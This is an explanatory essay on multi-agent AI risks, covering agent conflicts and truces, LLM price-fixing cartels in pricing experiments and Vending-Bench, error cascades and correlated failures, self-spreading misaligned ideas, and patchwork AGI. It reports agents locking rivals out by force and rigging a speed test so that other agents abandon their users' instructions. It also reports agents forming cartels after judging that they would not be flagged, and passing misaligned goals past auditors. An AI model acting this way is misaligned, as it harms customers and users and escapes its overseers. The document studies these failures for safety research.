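The way conflicts ended in Anthropic's experiment suggests that more capable models are more likely to settle them. The older models often fought until time ran out, while Mythos 5, which reached the most truces, is among the most capable. A truce requires some skill, since an agent has to work out why the others keep undoing its work and propose something they will accept.

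But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before they resolved the conflict productively. In some episodes one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic counts these as truces, so the 98% includes episodes in which agents used force. On a live website, such a fight could have harmed customers before the agents made peace. Anthropic concludes that models which are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action sooner. The game-building swarms are consistent with this, since Sonnet 5 managed to share files while the more powerful Mythos Preview kept its agents apart.

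Some truces, though better than sabotage, raise a different problem because the agents settle among themselves a question that their users should decide. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions.

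*ClashBench* gives mixed evidence on capability. The table shows results for models that ran in the same software, Claude Code. The GLM models are from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the Qwen models are from Alibaba.

| Model | Deliberately interfered | Finished its task and broke the other |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.6% | 25.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6% | 47.3% |
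| Qwen3.5-9B (small) | 61.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (large) | 70.2% | 61.2% |

Agents broke the other task more often with each new GLM version. That column counts only runs in which the agent also finished its own task, so an incompetent agent looks safer than it is. Deliberate interference is a better measure of how willing an agent is to do damage, and it fell and then rose across the GLM versions. OpenAI's newer models interfered less often. In OpenAI's own agent software, GPT-5.5 deliberately interfered in 68.3% of runs, and the three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in between 43.2% and 58.7%.

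Training probably explains much of this variation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, it began to threaten rivals and refuse refunds in a simulated business contest. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. Anderson fears a trade-off in which agents that are harder to exploit also hold more stubbornly to their own goals.

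Affonso likewise found that newer generations of models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. Together, the evidence suggests that capability helps an agent carry out whichever response it chooses, whether a lockout or a truce, and that the choice depends more on how its developer trained it than on how capable it is.

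### Agents that belong to different owners

All the agents in Anthropic's four experiments were Claude models, and the three in each conflict episode were copies of one model. Copies may make peace more easily because each can guess how the others will read an apology. The agents also had no clients who would complain if they conceded. An agent that gives up a client's project because a rival's agent won a speed test has arguably failed at its job. The results therefore can't show whether Mythos 5 would reach a truce with another company's agent, or whether that agent would keep to it.

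No company can easily find this out alone. Reid and colleagues point out that one organisation can't accurately simulate another's agents because it can't see how they work. They suggest that organisations would have to enter their agents into a shared test environment.

The closest study to such a test in 2026 is *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026). It covers more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different simulated person or organisation and had documents and instructions the others couldn't see. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and their interests ranged from shared to opposed.

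Agents with shared interests often failed to contact one another. They had a directory of the other agents, but whether they used it depended mostly on whether they were told in the task that someone else had a missing document. One legal agent reported that it had not received an expert's report, while an agent it had never contacted already had it. Agents with opposed interests often made poor deals. In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements had terms that could have been changed to help at least one side without hurting the other. Those 73 deals count as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' broad definition, which doesn't require hostility.

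However, the same researchers set up all the owners, and they make claims only about which failures occur, not how often. Affonso's study also includes games between models from different developers, but only for 16 models, most of them cheap. The most advanced models instead played against fixed strategies, such as always defecting. None of these studies repeats the three-language experiment with agents from different companies, so they don't show whether such a fight would end in a truce.

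The evidence on what might help is better. Tewolde and colleagues had six models from four developers play one another in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning.

In one-off games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Defecting was in line with their instructions, so this result shows that the models can find the selfish answer, but not that they would choose it without those instructions.

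The researchers then changed the rules around the games. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the average payoff without any changes was 0.07. Showing players a new partner's record raised it to between 0.23 and 0.32, and repeated play with the same partner raised it to 0.59. It reached 0.70 when players could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan they all knew in advance, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on what each player did.

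The server example shows why contracts work. Suppose both shops agree that an agent that asks constantly must pay the other agent 2 points. Whatever its rival does, an agent now gets 2 points if it asks sparingly and 1 if it asks constantly, so even a selfish agent asks sparingly. The simulation enforced these payments automatically, but real owners would need a platform or a court to enforce them. Enforceable contracts would also help sellers' agents keep a price-fixing deal, a form of cooperation that harms their customers.

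## Collusion: cooperation where competition is needed

Rival sellers can keep prices high without a contract or even exchanging messages. Suppose four sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. In every round, 100 buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 16 for it. They buy from the cheapest seller, and divide equally between sellers who tie for the lowest price.

With only one round, the price should fall to about 10. At any higher shared price, a seller who charges a penny less takes all 100 buyers, so every seller has a reason to undercut. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Buyers benefit, and sellers make almost no profit.

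Repetition changes the calculation, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. If all four charge 16, each sells 25 units at a profit of 6, which makes 150 a round. A seller who cuts the price to 15.99 sells 100 units and earns 599. But if the other three respond by charging 10 in every later round, that seller earns nothing from then on. Let δ be what the next round's profit is worth relative to this round's, which is less than 1 if sellers are impatient or the market might close. Keeping to the high price is then worth

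150 + 150δ + 150δ² + … = 150/(1 − δ),

while undercutting is worth nearly 600. Keeping to the high price pays if 150/(1 − δ) ≥ 600, so δ must be at least 0.75. With n sellers, each gives up a share 1/n of the total profit in every round to take all of it once, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two sellers need a δ of only 0.5, while eight need 0.875. Software that changes prices every hour meets the condition easily, since profit an hour from now is worth almost as much as profit today.

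The threat is also believable, because once everyone charges 10, no seller can gain by charging a different price. Nobody has to state the threat, as long as each seller expects the others to react.

However, the condition shows only that a price of 16 can last. Equally patient sellers could also sustain a price of 12 or 10. As Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the theory of repeated games describes which outcomes are possible but doesn't predict which one a given set of sellers will reach. Experiments are needed to find out which prices AI sellers settle on.

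### From learning programs to language models

*Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that fairly simple programs can learn by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, without being told to cooperate. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates how much each price will earn in the long run and corrects the estimate after every round. They also learned to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds.

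Many economists doubted that this would happen outside the laboratory, because the programs needed long and costly training and a competitor could easily exploit them. Both problems are smaller for language models, which are already trained and can cope with many different markets. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) therefore tested language models in the same kind of market.

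In one experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers over 300 rounds. Each copy received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and it wrote notes for itself to read in the next round. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, but not that its rival was a computer. The copies could communicate only through their prices. The two products differed slightly, so a cheaper seller gained customers without taking all of them. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both sellers would have charged 1.92.

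The experiment tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Neither mentions cooperation, and a shopkeeper could easily write either one. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The first brought the sellers close to a monopolist's profit, and the second led to an average price of 1.69.

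The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set its price again. Over 3,024 replays, prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The notes therefore influence prices, but these effects are small compared with a monopolist's markup of 0.92, so avoiding price wars probably only partly explains the agents' prices.

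The agents' punishments were also mild. When a rival's price dropped by 1, an agent's own next price dropped by an average of only about 0.10 under the first set of instructions and 0.02 under the second, far less than the punishment threatened in the four-seller example. These averages come mostly from ordinary fluctuations, so they may understate how an agent would react to a drastic cut. But when an agent with the first instructions competed against one with the second, the second agent charged less and earned more. The high prices may have lasted partly because neither seller tried hard enough to undercut the other.

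In theory, impatient sellers should compete harder. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, but the average price hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the theory, because they didn't tell the agents how much better, and a seller with only a mild preference for early profit could still sensibly keep its price high.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, still well above 1.47.

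Agents can collude in ways other than setting high prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) gave agents several products to sell and found that they divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues found that in auctions, bidders whose instructions stressed the benefit of low bids often bid well below what the item was worth to them, at the auctioneer's expense.

Bichler and colleagues found that prices depend heavily on how sellers set up their agents. They used a market like the four-seller example, but with two sellers, in which the cheaper one takes every customer. They paired seven ordinary learning programs in all 28 possible ways. After ten million rounds, 25 of the pairs had settled near the competitive price. Language models that saw a full record of past prices and chose a new price every round kept prices well above cost. But language models that worked from a summary,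 and chose a set of probabilities over prices only once every 25 rounds, gradually lowered their prices towards cost when they played against each other.

The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. But it does show that a competition authority that inspected only the model and its instructions could miss the cause. It also suggests a remedy, which is to use the second design. Sellers have little reason to adopt it, though, because two sellers who both use it earn less than two who both use the first.

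### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic's August 2026 study of agent groups included a pricing game much like the four-seller example. Three to eight agents sold goods with a wholesale cost of 10, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on which part of the market each would serve. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

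Anthropic then removed every direct way for the agents to communicate. They still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed what each seller charged.

The first result is clear evidence of collusion, because the agents put their agreement in writing. The second is harder to interpret, because identical sellers who compete fiercely also end up with identical prices, at or just above 10. Matching prices show collusion only if they are well above cost. Anthropic calls the second result collusion but doesn't report the price or how much buyers would have paid. Fish and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that agents can keep prices high without communicating, because it compares their prices with a competitive level.

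Anthropic attributes the result to the similarity of its agents, which were all Claude models. As in the prisoner's dilemma, copies that always make the same choice have good reason to cooperate. Their cooperation doesn't depend on threats or patience, because if one copy undercuts, they all do. Real sellers will use different models with different information, so similarity should be less reliable at keeping prices high outside the laboratory.

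### Cartels among vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation built by the testing company Andon Labs, mixes models from different developers. The models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, and can email, trade with and pay one another. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option. In an early contest, according to Claude World, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and recruited all three competitors.

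Opus 4.8 did this less often but did not stop. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which the model considered whether another agent might report it for collusion. It concluded that "tacit price coordination isn't flagged as against rules here", agreed to the plan by message, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. The coordination was in fact explicit, because the agreement was in writing. The model also frequently threatened price wars against agents that charged less than the agreed price, openly stating the punishment from the four-seller example.

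Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in a later contest against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Cartels also break down. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to sell drinks that all three bought at 1.50 dollars a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting a news report, recounts that Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than 2.15 dollars and then immediately charged 2.14. If every customer had bought from the cheapest seller, undercutting by one cent would have nearly tripled Sol's profit until the others reacted. Sol finished the contest first, according to TechFeed. Buyers gained little from the undercutting itself, since 2.14 dollars is still far above cost.

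Part of the cause may be the training against hostile agents that Anthropic left out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model states that this training and training in business skills accidentally contributed to misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.7, including dishonesty, but it doesn't mention cartels. Anderson lists cartels among the behaviours that disappeared when Anthropic dropped the training, but Andon Labs itself reports that it still found price-fixing in Opus 4.8.

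The training can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4 never had it and still kept prices high in Fish and colleagues' experiment. It seems more likely that the training made Claude readier to lie and to organise cartels, while the tendency to avoid price cuts comes from somewhere else. Removing the training also had drawbacks. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and it accepted much worse deals.

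Punishing collusion in training might not be a safe alternative. Anderson argues that if collusion still earns a high reward, an AI monitor that penalises it may teach agents to collude more subtly. The same concern applies outside markets, since agents have also cooperated in tests that required them to work independently, as in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### When there is no agreement to find

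In competition law, collusion usually requires an agreement between firms. Executives who meet and agree to charge 16 break the law in most countries, but a shopkeeper who sees a rival charging 16 and matches the price normally does not. Bichler and colleagues therefore avoid the word "collusion" for high prices that agents reach without communicating.

The Arena cartels leave messages that an investigator could read. The difficulty is deciding whether an agreement between two agents counts as one between their owners, who may not have wanted it or known of it. This is part of the wider problem of liability. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment send no messages. The economist Timo Klein warned in 2020 that such cases might be very difficult to prosecute, since a business may not know what strategy its software has learned.

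Sellers may not be able to find out whether a pricing model will collude by asking it. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion if it helped to set prices, and it answered that it would not. A careful seller and its rivals could all get this assurance, use the model in good faith, and still charge customers too much.

Authorities are beginning to respond. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, said that a company can't claim to take competition law seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he added. This puts pressure on companies to examine their pricing technology, but investigators still need to find an agreement between firms. They may sometimes find one in how the firms chose their software. One American law firm warns clients against adopting a pricing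 program on the understanding that rivals will use it too and that it will help to stabilise prices.

Regulators could also ban certain instructions, but the list would be hard to write. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, both sets of instructions were innocent, yet one produced much higher prices than the other. Some computer scientists propose looking for signs of collusion in the prices themselves. This avoids the question of intent but requires a way to tell collusion from an ordinary rise in costs or demand.

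### Would the same happen in real markets?

A sceptic can say these experiments make collusion easy. Most have only a few sellers, who sell one product at a known cost and never face a new competitor. In the four-seller example, a newcomer who charged 15 would take every buyer, and each extra seller makes the high price harder to maintain. The instructions also encourage collusion by stressing profit. Fish and colleagues called long-run profit the agent's "top priority", and models in Vending-Bench must do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. Opus 4.8 often realised it was in a simulation, where no customers could suffer. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the results don't prove how a model would act in a live business.

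The objection about instructions is stronger against Vending-Bench than against Fish and colleagues. Few companies would tell an employee to do whatever it takes, but nearly all want long-run profit, and an agent that served its owner well would have to pursue it. Adding an instruction to obey competition law might prevent a cartel agreed in writing, but it's unclear what that instruction would require of an agent that only reads its rivals' prices.

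Fish and colleagues varied their simple market by adding random changes in demand, giving one seller a better product, and giving the sellers different instructions. Prices stayed above the competitive level each time. They acknowledge that real markets are still much more complex. Entry by new sellers is the usual reason cartels fail, and none of these changes tests it.

Evidence from real markets is more limited. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing of any kind. Collusion would produce that pattern, but so would software that is better at estimating what each customer will pay.

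## How errors spread, and why many agents fail at once

The pricing agents that matched one another to the penny were all copies of one model, so whatever led one to a high price probably led the others to it too. Agents this similar can also make the same mistake at the same time, which is called a correlated failure. A shared instruction or environment can cause correlated failures too. A cascade instead starts with one agent's failure, which spreads to others through the links between them.

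Suppose an accountancy firm uses ten agents to prepare tax returns. In a cascade, one agent might misread a new rule and record its reading in shared notes, which the other nine then follow. In a correlated failure, all ten might read the rule for themselves and misread it in the same way. The two failures need different precautions. Removing the shared notes would stop the cascade but not the correlated failure. Running five of the agents on another model might save half the returns from the correlated failure, but those five could still copy a mistake from the notes.

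In finance, these mechanisms are called contagion and common exposure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies both concepts to groups of agents that share a model. Anderson makes a similar distinction for misaligned behaviour, which may pass from agent to agent or come from something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository.

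### The threshold at 1

Say that an agent with an error sends messages to 8 others, and that each has a probability of 0.1 of accepting the error and then passing it on in the same way. On average the agent gives the error to 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 others, they give it to 0.8² = 0.64 more, and so on. Counting the agent that started it, the average total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

The error dies out after reaching about five agents, however large the network is.

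If the probability rises to 0.15, the mean is 1.2, and each wave is on average larger than the one before. The error still doesn't reach everyone, because more and more of the messages go to agents that already have it. Suppose it eventually reaches a fraction z of a large, randomly mixed network. Each agent then receives an average of 1.2z messages that are each enough to persuade it, and it escapes only if it receives none, which has probability e^(−1.2z). So z = 1 − e^(−1.2z), which gives z ≈ 0.31, meaning that an error that takes hold reaches about 31% of the network. About two times in three, the error dies out early because the first few agents happen not to pass it on.

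| Chance that each of 8 contacts accepts the error | Mean number of new agents | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.7 on average |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 5 on average |
| 0.12 | 0.96 | 25 on average |
| 0.15 | 1.2 | Either a few, or about 31% of the network |

Small changes matter most near the threshold. Going from 0.10 to 0.12 makes the average spread five times as large.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) takes this threshold from the study of epidemics. It also shows why making the first error rare isn't enough. If agents make an average of one error per 10,000 decisions, a group has a 63% chance of at least one error after 10,000 decisions and is almost certain to have one after 100,000. The damage in a large group therefore depends mostly on how far an error spreads.

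### Links, trust and checking

Agents can also drop an error after accepting it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models a group that talks in rounds. The number of agents that believe a false claim grows at first if βL > δ, where β is the chance that one agent's output persuades another in a given round, L measures how well connected the group is, and δ is the share of believers who abandon the claim each round. If every agent listens to k others, L equals k. With four links each and a β of 0.05, the claim spreads at first unless at least a fifth of its believers drop it each round.

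Hubs make L larger than the average number of links per agent. If an orchestrator exchanges messages with 100 subagents that don't talk to one another, the average agent has about two links, but L is 10, the square root of 100. An error that reaches the orchestrator can spread directly to every subagent, so checking the orchestrator's messages does far more good than checking one subagent's.

Xie and colleagues planted a single false claim in groups of agents with four different network shapes. It reached between 82% and 100% of the agents. The best-fitting values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, which means that agents almost never gave up the claim once they had relied on it. The researchers then added software that tracks claims through the agents' messages and intervenes when a false one begins to spread. This prevented the false claim from taking over in at least 89% of runs.

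Whether an agent accepts an error depends partly on how much it trusts the source, and agents may trust inherited work more than they should. Wu and colleagues gave agents another agent's half-finished work that was heading towards a forbidden action. Across four set-ups, agents did harm in 0 to 5% of normal tasks and in 40 to 95% of the tasks they took over. They were also more likely to do harm when continuing this work than when someone asked them for it directly. An agent that would rarely think of a harmful shortcut itself may still take one that looks like established practice. However, the researchers produced the unsafe work using a model with weakened safeguards, and they tested only one handover at a time, so they didn't observe an error spreading through several agents.

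### Why more suspicion is not a cure

If agents never believed one another, no cascade could spread, but the agents would be useless as a group. Two experiments in Anthropic's August 2026 study show this tradeoff.

In one test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, in a world it couldn't see, relying on partly overlapping reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. Newer Claude models generally coped better. When that rate was higher, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

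In the other, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that should have led the group to the better one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents that each tossed a coin would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time, so for most models the discussion helped little or not at all.

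More suspicion would help the agent with the lying scout, because it should give less weight to the source that disagrees with the others. But the group of four fails when its members side with the majority and discount the one agent that disagrees, because that agent has a deciding fact. Anthropic concludes that making agents more trusting or more suspicious across the board would fix one fault and worsen the other. The same applies to cascades, since a correction is also a message from one agent to another. Agents that are hard to persuade of a false claim may be just as hard to correct once they have accepted one.

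An agent can still tell the liar from the lone witness by keeping track of what each scout reports. The liar repeatedly contradicts scouts that saw the same thing, while the witness reports something that no other scout was in a position to know. Mythos 5's results suggest that a model can be good at both distrusting the liar and believing the witness. Anthropic points out that people don't rely on individual judgement alone. They also have reputations to lose, and courts that discount the word of an interested party but protect a single witness, whereas agents mostly have no equivalent.

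### Ten agents with one fault

The threshold model assumes that agents accept or reject an error independently, which may not be true of copies of one model. An average acceptance rate of 10% could mean that each agent has its own 10% chance of accepting any given error, or that all the copies accept the same tenth of errors and reject the rest. The mean number of new agents that accept an error is 0.8 in both cases, but in the second, a tenth of errors can spread through the whole network.

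Agents can also fail together without any contact. If ten agents each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.01¹⁰, or once in 10²⁰ trials. If the agents are identical and receive identical inputs, they all fail whenever one does, which is once in 100 trials. Both groups average 0.1 failures per trial, so someone testing the agents one at a time would get the same results for both.

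Most real groups fall in between, but even slight similarity among agents greatly raises the chance that they fail together. If a shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each agent's failures, all ten fail together about once in 1,000 trials. A company that adds a second and third agent to check the first one's work may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

Anthropic found several cases of agents making the same choices. When 30 agents on one model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop where agents could write about anything, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another swarm was asked to build something impressive, more than half of its agents chose either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light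 or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar problems, although they could have warned one another.

Thinking alike helps agents when they have to agree, for example on a date format, but does harm when they need to make different choices, as with branch names, delivery routes or requests to a busy server. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more than its own did. But agents can also fail together for reasons other than thinking alike. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that critical services may all come to depend on a few cloud and model providers, any of which could then be a single point of failure.

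Using models from several developers might help less than one would hope. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading decisions. They set aside the part of each model's behaviour that sensibly followed the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. If each of N agents has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is r, the variance of the group's average error is

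(1 − r)σ²/N + rσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. For these seven models, the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so even a very large group would still have had about half that variance.

Errors were more alike between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same developer made no significant difference. This gives some reason to doubt Anderson's advice that the model monitoring a group of agents should come from a different family, so that it doesn't fail along with them. The evidence is limited to seven models, which make only 21 pairs, and to one task, trading. A monitor from another family is still a sensible precaution, but its errors may not be independent of the agents' errors.

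Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets. When the agents had accurate information, replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to the true value, so similar behaviour did no harm. Then they gave every agent the same false commentary that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30% too high, with an instruction to trade on the lower figure. In markets with only language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. It isn't surprising that many agents followed the instruction, and human traders might have believed the commentary too. But the error grew as language models replaced random traders, whereas independent mistakes would have tended to cancel out.

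### The flash crash of 2010

Automated trading showed both mechanisms long before language models. In the flash crash, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in just over half an hour. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, a fund had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, when traders were already nervous. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

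Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised trading volume without bringing in many new buyers, and the fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. These trades were a cascade, because each program's trades set off the next program's. Many firms had also set their systems to pause after a sudden price movement, which was a reasonable precaution for each firm on its own. When prices fell sharply, many of these systems stopped trading at about the same time, which removed buyers when they were needed. The pauses were a correlated response to a common signal.

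An automatic five-second halt in the futures market interrupted the selling, and prices there began to recover. A pause is a good remedy for a cascade because it temporarily cuts the links between agents. It does less for a correlated failure if the agents resume with the same fault.

The crash is a precedent for the mechanism but not for AI agents as such, because the programs followed fairly simple rules and a person had ordered the original sale.

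### Ideas that pass from agent to agent

Language models can pass on goals and beliefs as well as orders and errors. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that cause the agents that adopt them to pass them on. They gave one of six coding agents such an idea and let the group work. A harmless devotion to whales spread through a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which switched from their coding task to working on software for translating whale calls. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

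The researchers also tested chains of agents that met in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation, keeping only their files. An idea that passes on with probability p tends to keep spreading if each agent meets more than 1/p others, because each agent then passes it to more than one other on average. Ideas that told agents to perform some action passed on 55% of the time if the agent had saved them in the standing instructions it read at the start of each session, so two meetings per agent would be enough to keep them spreading. If the agent had saved them in some other file, they passed on 17% of the time, and six meetings would be needed. Companies can therefore make spread much harder by not letting agents rewrite their own standing instructions.

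Ideas often changed as they spread between agents. One began as praise for America's technological dominance and ended as a remark about the importance of the computers the agents were running on. It kept spreading but no longer served its original purpose.

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the danger real but limited for now. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. A short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves made agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers searched for versions that would get past it. Warned agents often persuaded the other agent to delete the idea. The method that had worked in the chains failed on a mock social network for agents. On the real network, Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts but no clear success.

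They expect some of this to change. At present, an attacker who wants to take over a group of coding agents usually needs to compromise only one, because they share a machine. As companies give specialised agents separate permissions, spreading an idea from agent to agent may become the only way to reach some of them. The idea would also be hard to remove, because the company would have to reset most of the affected agents at once to keep them from passing it back to one another.

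A warning also helps only if an agent can recognise what it should resist. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that models drifted towards antisocial behaviour just by playing three-player games, and that repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse.

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied an influence that is harder still to notice. Language models can have odd internal associations. For example, mentioning a particular number can make a model more likely to name a particular animal. The researchers told the first of six agents in a chain to favour a number associated with lions. The agents' messages didn't mention lions, but the last agent still named them about three times as often as usual.

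The association accounts for only part of that increase, since conversations about random numbers also changed the answers. Compared with those conversations, the last agent showed a clear effect for only three of the ten animals tested. The researchers also looked for numbers that would make agents less truthful, and found average differences of one percentage point or less. These were small models, and the danger is so far mostly theoretical. But the associations differ from model to model, so this influence can spread only among agents with the same model. Mixing models would help limit that spread, even if it does little about their other shared errors.

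Later evidence is less reassuring about defences. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents passed misaligned goals to later agents through memory. An AI auditor reduced the transmission rate from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory altogether still left a rate of 11%, because agents passed the goals on through other files. Agents may also follow one another when nobody has planted an idea, as when some continued the attack on Hugging Face because their peers were doing it.

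### Two weeks with live agents

Most of these experiments took place in simplified settings. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, instead gave each agent an email account, lasting memory and control of its own computer, and connected the agents through a chat server. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The set-up also let strangers talk to the agents, against the software's security advice. The results show that certain failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in a well-run company.

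The agents readily taught one another useful things. One that had worked out how to download research papers helped another do the same on a differently configured machine, and the two solved several problems along the way. Agents also passed on unsafe practices this way. A researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules that the researcher could later change, and the agent shared these rules with a second agent without being asked. A company can't block this kind of exchange without losing the benefits of agents learning from one another.

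Agreement between agents can also create false confidence. In another case, two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account. Both correctly suspected a trick, but they checked by asking the owner through that same account, which an impostor would have controlled. One agent then praised the other's identical conclusion as "good redundancy". The second opinion added almost nothing, because both agents had relied on the same flawed check and both would have been wrong if the email's claim had been true.

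Agents can also pass on warnings. One agent noticed that a researcher was asking both it and another agent to move files, and recognised this as an attempt to probe their systems. It warned the other agent, which had already complied but promised to refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of that promise in the second agent's memory files, so that agent may well have complied the next time someone asked.

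## What a group can do that its members cannot

In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, one agent taught another to download research papers, which spread a skill that one member already had. Some groups also gain abilities that no member has. A hospital can transplant a heart, although nobody who works there could do it alone. The boldest claim of this kind about AI is that general intelligence could first appear in a group of agents.

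### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general ability alone. They call this patchwork AGI. Most AI safety methods assume that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer could test before release.

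The argument starts from agents' uneven skills. A model may reason like someone with a doctorate on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Developers also surround each model with software designed for a particular field, which helps it there but may make it worse elsewhere. Cost adds to the specialisation, because the best models are too expensive for most tasks and businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough for one job.

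The next premise is that agents can easily hand work to one another. Suppose no single agent can write a certain financial report, but a group can. One agent plans the report and asks a second to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, a fourth writes and runs code to look for trends, and the first combines the results into the finished report.

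The agents also need a way to find and understand one another. Shared standards already provide some of this. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets them exchange tasks. An orchestrator could direct the work, or agents could buy one another's services in a market with nobody in charge. Tomašev and colleagues think these standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later.

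A network with enough different skills could therefore do whatever people routinely do, even if no single system could yet. It might gain this ability gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better orchestrator. The network could even include people, as long as they did narrow jobs and the agents set the goals.

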